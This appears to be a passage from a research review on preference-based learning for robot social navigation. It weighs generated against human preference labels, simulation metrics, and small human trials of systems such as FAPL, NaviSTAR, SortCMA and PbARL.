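Kim and colleagues warn against treating a program's labels as a substitute for people's. They labelled pairs of segments both by hand and with a program that chose whichever segment earned more task reward, and the two sets of labels often disagreed. In one pair, the program chose a simulated four-legged robot that had got closer to its goal but was lying on its back, while the person chose the robot that was still upright. A standard reward model averaged 79.6 on walking and hopping tasks with the program's labels but only 62.4 with human ones, so a test with generated labels can overstate how well a method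 would do with human labels. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) likewise concludes that the two kinds of label aren't interchangeable.

The human labels in that experiment also relied on rules. The researchers did the labelling themselves, using written instructions to rank a fallen robot lower even if it was closer to the goal. A program could follow the same instruction if someone included it and gave the program a way to detect a fall. With SPLC, as with a hand-written reward, someone has to think of every relevant criterion in advance. Its designers chose the order of the criteria and the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, much as other researchers choose reward weights.

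Generated preferences are less problematic when a study tests whether an algorithm can recover a known preference. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) simulates each robot action 50 times, because pedestrians may respond differently each time, and has a synthetic user compare the spread of outcomes. One version weighs outcomes by their probability, and another distorts the probabilities, as people often do with risks. The learner recovered a better reward when it assumed the same attitude to risk as the user. This is a sound test of the algorithm, but it can't show which attitude pedestrians have.

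### Answers written by people, rejected answers made by editing

Generated preferences are also used to tune language models. *E-SocialNav* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tunes a small model that takes an image from a robot's camera and answers questions such as what the robot should do. The tuning uses direct preference optimization, which needs a preferred and a rejected answer for each image. A human annotator wrote the preferred answer, and the researchers changed facts in it to make the rejected one, so that "stop" might become "continue straight".

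A person therefore supplied one answer in each pair, but nobody compared the two. The label depends on the assumption that the original answer is better than the edited one. This is reasonable when the edit sends the robot into someone's path, but less so when both actions would be acceptable, such as waiting or moving slowly to one side.

The annotations come from a dataset that Payandeh, Song and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Social-LLaVA*. They acknowledge that a scene may have several socially compliant responses, or none that people agree on. Xiao and colleagues used 265 images for training and 60 for testing. They scored the answers on similarity to the annotators' wording and on how often the recommended action exactly matched the annotator's. The table shows one of the similarity scores, BERTScore F1, and converts the match rates into numbers of images.

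| Model | Text similarity | Matching actions, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, not tuned | 0.059 | 25 |
| GPT-4o, not tuned | 0.254 | 27 |
| Social-LLaVA | 0.641 | 29 |
| E-SocialNav before preference stage | 0.604 | 26 |
| E-SocialNav after preference stage | 0.688 | 33 |

Text similarity is a poor measure of the choice of action. Before the preference stage, E-SocialNav scored about ten times as high as Claude on similarity but matched only one more action. Most of the similarity gap probably arises because E-SocialNav had been tuned on text in the annotators' style. The preference stage then added seven matching actions, which is encouraging but a small gain on a test of 60 images.

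An exact match is also a narrow standard. Xiao and colleagues describe a failure in which the model recommended stopping but the annotator recommended turning left slowly. They take this as a sign that a single social standard for navigation is hard to set, and they plan user studies. Payandeh and colleagues had already asked 15 people to score their own model's answers, and its recommended actions averaged 4.19 out of 5, compared with 2.77 for GPT-4V. However, the participants rated written answers, and a robot can carry out "stop and wait" gently or by braking hard in front of someone.

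A language model can also choose the preferred option itself. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o looks at three to six possible paths drawn on a camera image and picks the one that best follows social norms. The researchers used its choices on 4,851 images to train a smaller model that is fast enough to use on a robot. They describe the model as a proxy for the average human, but they graded the robot's runs on measures such as time spent in people's personal space, partly to rely less on surveys.

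### Two questions to ask of any such paper

A reader can sort these studies by asking whether a person made the comparison and whether a person judged the result.

| Work | Source of the comparisons | How researchers judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| *NaviSTAR* | More than ten supervisors | Simulation scores, and ratings by eight people who met the robot |
| *SPLC* | A fixed rule | Success, collisions, timeouts and time |
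| *E-SocialNav* | Human answers paired with edited versions | Similarity to the annotators' text and actions |
| *From Obstacles to Etiquette* | GPT-4o | Measures of interruption and personal space |

The second question matters more for a claim that people like a robot's behaviour. If pedestrians rated an SPLC robot as more considerate than competing robots, the origin of its labels would hardly matter. A robot trained on thousands of human comparisons could still annoy the people it meets, because the reward model may have learned the wrong preferences from those comparisons, or training may have reinforced behaviour that the model scored too highly.

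## Whether people judge preference-tuned robots to be better

To find out whether people prefer preference-tuned robots, researchers need human judges and a comparison robot that differs only in its reward. Few studies have both. Many report only simulated runs, which are easy to repeat hundreds of times.

### Results in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested FAPL, their policy with a reward learned entirely from comparisons, in 500 new simulated scenes at each of three crowd sizes. The table shows the share of time each robot spent within 0.3 m of a pedestrian, and the average travel time in the largest crowd. CADRL, SARL and RGL used the standard hand-written reward. Like FAPL, APL used learned rewards, but it had no demonstrations or exploration stage.

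| Policy | Too close, 5 pedestrians | Too close, 10 | Too close, 15 | Travel time, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 20.3% | 25.8% | 43.5% | 41.3 s |
| SARL | 13.7% | 17.2% | 25.1% | 38.7 s |
| RGL | 28.8% | 35.4% | 47.4% | 32.7 s |
| APL | 2.9% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 31.9 s |
| FAPL | 1.8% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 34.1 s |

With 15 pedestrians, FAPL spent 4.8% of the time too close to someone (roughly 1.6 seconds per trip), compared with 25.1% for SARL (roughly 9.7 seconds). FAPL also arrived sooner, but the travel times need some caution because CADRL's average of 41.3 seconds exceeds the 40-second timeout.

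The demonstrations contributed little to this result. APL, which used none, achieved about nine tenths of the reduction from SARL's figure to FAPL's at every crowd size. But SARL differs from FAPL in its network and training algorithm as well as its reward, and it had a narrower view here than in earlier work.

The test also suited FAPL because it counted any distance under 0.3 m as too close, while the hand-written reward penalised only distances under 0.2 m. Wang and colleagues didn't train a rival policy with a 0.3 m penalty, which would have shown how much of FAPL's lead came from the choice of threshold. Such a policy might not have done well, because Pohland and colleagues found that SARL often became too cautious to arrive on time when they widened the penalised zone.

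De Heuvel and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between three policies, each tuned on the choices people made in one interface, and a baseline policy trained on the task reward alone. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated runs past a person who stood still.

| Measure | Baseline | Virtual reality | Top-down video | First-person video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance to person | 1.25 m | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m |
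| Collisions | 5.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m |
| Travel time | 9.8 s | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s |
| Total turning | 2.8 rad | 3.2 rad | 3.1 rad | 4.1 rad |

The virtual-reality policy kept 8 cm further from the person than the baseline did. It also collided in six more runs out of 1,000, a difference that could easily be chance. De Heuvel and colleagues describe the tuned policies as smoother, based on paths plotted in four scenes, but all three tuned policies turned more in total than the baseline did.

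It isn't clear how well the policies reflect people's choices. Participants tended to favour straighter paths in video than in virtual reality, and the policy tuned on top-down video took the straightest paths. But the policy tuned on first-person video took the longest and most curved paths, contrary to those choices. The cause could be the reward model or ordinary variation between training runs. Training several policies on the same answers would help to distinguish these causes, but the researchers report only one policy for each interface. They didn't ask the 31 participants to judge the finished policies.

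Both studies evaluate robots on distance, collisions and time, but it is unclear whether such metrics are adequate. On FAPL's project page, Wang and colleagues say that the time a robot spends too close to people is insufficient for judging social compliance. If these metrics match people's judgement poorly, a better score is weak evidence that people would be pleased with the robot, whichever kind of reward it was trained on.

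One of the two results is weaker than the other, though. In Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues' data, ratings fell as robots spent more time within 0.4 m of someone, and the relation was weaker for time within 0.8 m. People would therefore probably welcome a robot that spent four fifths less time within 0.3 m of them. There is much less reason to think they would notice whether it passed at 1.25 or 1.33 m.

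Testing on a physical robot doesn't solve the problem if the evaluation stays the same. In the low-light test of HALO, Seneviratne and colleagues added their learned reward to a classic planner, the dynamic window approach. They describe the result as more socially aware because the robot left a large gap around pedestrians. But the robot did worse on their metrics. Its success rate fell from 100% to 70%, and its greatest departure from a human-driven path rose from 0.68 to 1.57 m on average. Ratings from the pedestrians could have helped settle whether the learned reward improved the robot's behavior, but the researchers report none.

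### FAPL among people

Wang and colleagues had people rate FAPL and two other policies, SARL and APL. Ten participants, eight men and two women with a mean age of 21.9, walked between set points in an open space of about 23 by 16 m while a robot crossed the same space. The researchers split them into two groups and tested each group with all three policies in three scenarios, for 18 tests in total. The order was random, and participants didn't know which policy was controlling the robot. After each test, they rated the robot's comfort and naturalness from 1 to 5.

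The trial used SARL for comparison because it had done best among the earlier methods on one simulation metric, spending the least time too close to people. Pedestrians in the trial never encountered RGL, so we don't know whether they would have liked it more or less than SARL.

Wang and colleagues present the scores in a chart and give no averages or significance test in the text. They report results separately for participants who came within 0.6 m of the robot for more than two seconds and for everyone else. Those who came close rated FAPL clearly higher for both comfort and naturalness. The others saw little difference in comfort and tended to give all three policies middling scores. Their naturalness ratings were similar to the close group's, which the researchers attribute to the noise of the robot's sudden stops, since people could hear it from a distance.

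In interviews, participants praised FAPL for acting early. One liked that it turned to make room before they got near it, and another liked that it took a detour from the start instead of heading into the middle of the crowd. A metric such as minimum distance would not capture this, because a robot that moves aside early can pass at the same distance as one that swerves at the last moment. These comments are the best evidence from the trial that people valued something about FAPL besides the extra distance it kept.

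### Other explanations for FAPL's ratings

Dividing people by closeness makes the result harder to interpret because the robot's behavior affects who is in the close group. A policy that keeps away from people leaves fewer of them in that group, and those who remain may have had unusual encounters. If SARL crowded four people in a test and FAPL crowded only one, comparing the close groups would compare four people's ratings with one person's and leave out the three whom FAPL did not crowd. This could make FAPL look better or worse than it was. Comparing everyone's ratings would avoid the problem but would include people who barely noticed the robot.

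The close group also leaves out many ordinary passes. Someone walking at 1 m/s past a stationary robot spends at most 1.2 seconds within 0.6 m of its centre. A person would usually have to slow down, walk alongside the robot or meet it more than once to reach two seconds. The ratings that favour FAPL most clearly may therefore reflect awkward encounters better than brief ones.

Even if people did prefer FAPL, its learned reward may not be the only reason. APL learned from as many comparisons as FAPL, so the number of comparisons can't explain FAPL's lead over APL. That lead most likely comes from the demonstrations and exploration. Wang and colleagues partly credit the demonstrations for FAPL's natural movement.

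APL is the more useful comparison for judging the learned reward, because its reward differs from SARL's and it uses no demonstrations. If pedestrians had rated APL well above SARL, that would suggest preference learning was responsible for much of the difference, though the different networks and training algorithms could also explain it. The text doesn't include that comparison.

The robot's forced stops may also have lowered SARL's ratings. In simulation, the robot could immediately move in any direction, so training did not discourage SARL from turning more than 90 degrees. The physical robot had to stop for these turns, which may explain the abrupt stops that annoyed one participant.

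FAPL learned in the same simulated world but stopped less often. The people who compared its trajectories may have disliked sharp turns, in which case the fewer stops were a real benefit of learning from them. But a hand-written penalty for sharp turns might have removed most of SARL's stops too. The trial compares FAPL with a method that had an obvious and possibly easy to fix fault on this robot.

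The sample is also smaller than the number of questionnaires suggests. If each group had five people, every policy received 30 ratings for comfort, but these came from only six tests. People in the same test saw the same robot make the same movements, so a single bad stop could lower five ratings at once. A standard correction gives the number of independent ratings that would carry as much information:

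$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of ratings, $m$ is the number of people in each test and $\rho$ is the correlation between their ratings. With 30 ratings, five people per test and a correlation of 0.5, the ratings are worth about 10 independent ones. The correlation of 0.5 is assumed, and the correction doesn't account for the same people rating each policy three times.

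A small trial can still give clear evidence if its results are consistent. If the three policies were equally good and the six cases (two groups in three scenarios each) were independent, FAPL would have a 1 in 729 chance of coming first in all six. Wang and colleagues don't report how often it came first.

### Changing the reward but not the network

NaviSTAR, a later system from the same laboratory, allows a better comparison. Wang and colleagues trained two networks, each with a hand-written reward and with a reward learned from people's comparisons, and tested the four resulting policies. SRNN, the older network, tracks how the robot and pedestrians move relative to each other over time. NaviSTAR replaces it with a transformer, a network that learns which people and past moments to give the most weight.

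Eight people, seven of them men, then met a physical robot running each policy. They kept the same starting places, goals and behavior for each policy, which made the encounters easier to compare but less natural. They didn't know which policy the robot was using. The researchers added each person's scores for comfort and naturalness and multiplied the sum by ten, giving a scale from 20 to 100.

| Network | Hand-written reward | Learned reward | Difference |
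|---|---|---|---|
| SRNN | 80 | 89 | 9 |
| Transformer | 86 | 93 | 7 |

The learned reward did better than the other reward with both networks, by an average of 8 points. The newer network's average advantage over the older one was 5 points. This is the most direct evidence from the two live trials that people prefer a robot trained on preferences, because each comparison of the rewards used the same network, so a better network can't explain the difference.

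However, the training procedure changed along with the reward. The policies with a learned reward used FAPL's procedure and its soft actor-critic algorithm, while the transformer with a hand-written reward used PPO. Some of the 8 points may therefore be due to the algorithm.

Eight points on this scale equals 0.4 of a point per question on the original five-point scale. If each person answered once per policy, the 7-point difference for the transformer would be equivalent to raising about six of the 16 answers by one point. The researchers report neither the spread of the scores nor a significance test. If the difference between two policies has a standard deviation of one point across people, a trial would need about 49 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.4. With eight people, it would have that chance only if the average difference were about one point.

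Even the lowest-rated robot, which used the older network and the hand-written reward, averaged 4 out of 5 for comfort and naturalness. People in this trial didn't find the metric-trained robots unpleasant, and they found the preference-tuned ones at most somewhat better.

NaviSTAR's simulations show that a metric can rank policies differently depending on the test. Wang and colleagues wrote a "social score" that combines travel time, closeness to people within 0.45 m and failures, with weights they set by hand. In simulations with a 90-degree field of view, close to the physical robot's 86 degrees, SRNN scored 80.4, the transformer with a hand-written reward 85.1 and SRNN with a learned reward 89.3. People ranked the three policies in the same order, giving them 80, 86 and 89, though the closeness of the numbers is a coincidence of scale. In another set of simulations, with 10, 15 or 20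 pedestrians, the transformer with a hand-written reward beat SRNN with a learned reward at every crowd size. Those results alone would have wrongly suggested that people would prefer the transformer, although the 3-point difference in ratings from eight people may be noise.

### Robots judged on video

The online study by Keselman and colleagues had far more judges, with 113 people. Its robots all used the same planner and differed only in the values of 12 settings. SortCMA chose these values using comparisons, while the metric-based method used a formula that combined success, progress to the goal, path irregularity, travel time, distance to pedestrians and time to collision.

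Viewers who ranked the robots preferred SortCMA to this rival about 42% of the time, averaged over the four scenes. SortCMA did better in the separate ratings, where it was always among the best. Only the rating videos marked collisions, so it isn't clear which result is the better guide to what people want. The marks gave viewers more complete information, but they may also have drawn attention to collisions at the expense of everything else.

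A second preference-tuned robot, PrefGP, did much worse. Depending on the scene, 68% to 88% of viewers preferred the metric-tuned robot to it, and its ratings were always among the lowest. Both preference-tuned robots learned from pairwise choices, so the difference probably lies in how the methods used them. SortCMA tries a batch of settings, has a person sort the resulting trajectories by comparing them in pairs, and moves the next batch towards the highest-ranked settings, without modelling the reasons for the choices. PrefGP fits a weighted sum of ordinary metrics to the choices and then picks the settings that score highest on that sum.

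Keselman and colleagues also fitted such a weighted sum to the choices made while tuning SortCMA, then used it to tune new settings. The resulting robots didn't reproduce the behaviour the choices had favoured, and in the example they show, the robot failed to reach its goal. The same choices can therefore produce a well-liked robot with one method and a poor one with another. The weighted sum may have been too crude, since it can't represent, for example, a gap that matters only when the robot is moving fast. FAPL's reward network doesn't have this limitation, but no viewer in this study compared it with the others.

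The researchers tuned each robot separately for each scene and tested it in the same scene. This is fair to all the methods, but it doesn't show whether people would like any of the robots in a new scene. The pedestrians came from recordings, so they couldn't react to the robot.

Choi and colleagues compared their drink-delivery robot only with robots with random settings. Naver Labs Europe's *fast adaptation of reinforcement learned robot navigation skills to human preferences*, a page about this work, argues that even an expert's settings may be unsatisfactory because desirable behaviour depends on the people the robot meets. A comparison with a robot that used an expert's settings would have tested that argument.

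### When tuning costs competence

In FAPL's and NaviSTAR's trials, people rated comfort and naturalness, but these ratings might not reveal whether the robot had become worse at its job. A robot could make people more comfortable by giving way to everyone, but arrive late as a result. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, measured both sides of this trade-off. Their robot is an arm that feeds a seated person with a spoon, so the results aren't evidence about navigation, but they show what can go wrong when researchers tune a competent policy to preferences.

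The usual approach, plain fine-tuning, continues to train the policy on the learned reward, and the policy can forget the task in the process. The researchers' own method, PbARL, leaves the original policy fixed and trains a second network, an encoder, to adjust its actions. It works as follows:

1. In each situation, the program takes ten actions that the original policy might choose, ranked by how likely it is to choose them.
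2. The encoder changes each action slightly.
3. A reward model trained on one person's comparisons ranks the changed actions again.
4. Training penalises the encoder for moving actions too far from the originals, and for any mismatch between the two rankings.

For the feeding task, the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{distance}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{ranking}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{KL}} + L_{\text{dynamics}}$$

The last two terms keep the encoder's internal description of actions orderly and make it useful for predicting what happens next. The distance term is looser than it first appears. For an action that moves by a distance $d$, Wang and colleagues print it as

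$$d^2 + \max(0,\, 1 - d^2) = \max(d^2,\, 1)$$

so an action can move by up to 1 without any increase in the penalty. The term limits how far the encoder can depart from the original policy but doesn't hold it close.

A program simulated users with different preferences and answered 5,000 comparisons for each. For a user with balanced preferences, the original policy fed successfully in 92% of simulated tests. Plain fine-tuning reduced this to 73%, while PbARL kept it at 88%. The reward model's average score rose from 11.2 for the original policy to 45.6 with plain fine-tuning and 50.7 with PbARL, so the score alone would not have shown that plain fine-tuning made feeding less reliable.

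In a later test with a physical feeding arm, eight people each gave 200 preference labels, 10 after watching the arm itself and 190 from videos, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each person. The arm then fed them using the original policy, plain fine-tuning and PbARL, three times each in random order. Participants rated how satisfied they were and how personalised the robot's behaviour seemed. PbARL scored significantly higher than the other two methods on both ratings.

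Plain fine-tuning made the robot seem more personalised than the original policy, but participants weren't significantly more satisfied with it. The fine-tuned robot slowed down for cautious people, for example, but sometimes didn't bring the spoon close enough to the mouth. With only eight participants, the study could have missed a real difference in satisfaction.

A navigation policy can lose competence in the same way. In de Heuvel and colleagues' earlier experiment with EnQuery, several tuned policies stayed much further from a person but reached their goals less often. Someone waiting for a delivery would notice the missed goals, but a pedestrian who rated only their own comfort might not.

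### The trials side by side

The table lists trials in which people judged the result of preference tuning. It isn't complete, and it leaves out the trials of *PTDRLHF* with a physical robot and studies that compared preference-tuned versions only with each other.

| Trial | Who judged | Sample | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAPL, Wang and colleagues | Pedestrians around the robot | 10 people, 18 tests | SARL (hand-written reward) and APL (no demonstrations) | FAPL higher for comfort and naturalness among those who came close; little difference in comfort among the rest |
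| NaviSTAR, Wang and colleagues | People who met the robot | 8 people | The same networks with a hand-written reward | 93 against 86, and 89 against 80 |
| SortCMA, Keselman and colleagues | Online viewers of simulated robots | 113 people | The same planner tuned to a formula | In rankings, one win, one tie and two losses; always among the best in ratings |
| PrefGP, Keselman and colleagues | The same viewers | 113 people | The same planner tuned to a formula | Lost in all four scenes |
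| Choi and colleagues | The people who had made the comparisons, watching videos | 5 people, 30 comparisons | Random settings | Preferred in 28 of 30 |
| PbARL, Wang and colleagues (feeding, not navigation) | The people the robot fed | 8 people | The original policy and plain fine-tuning | Higher satisfaction than both |

The results were clearest in the trials of Choi and colleagues and PbARL, where people judged robots tuned to their own answers. SortCMA and PrefGP were judged by online viewers after someone else had tuned them, with mixed results for one and poor results for the other. This could mean preference tuning satisfies the people who supply the preferences more than it satisfies others. However, Choi and colleagues also used the weakest baseline, and feeding someone is a more personal task than passing them in a corridor.

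Researchers could test whether people prefer a robot tuned to their own answers by having each person meet one such robot and another tuned to somebody else's answers, without telling them which is which. De Heuvel and colleagues store each participant's choices separately, so a first attempt could use their data. But with only 25 pairs per person in each interface, reward models trained on one person's choices might be too crude for anyone to notice the difference.
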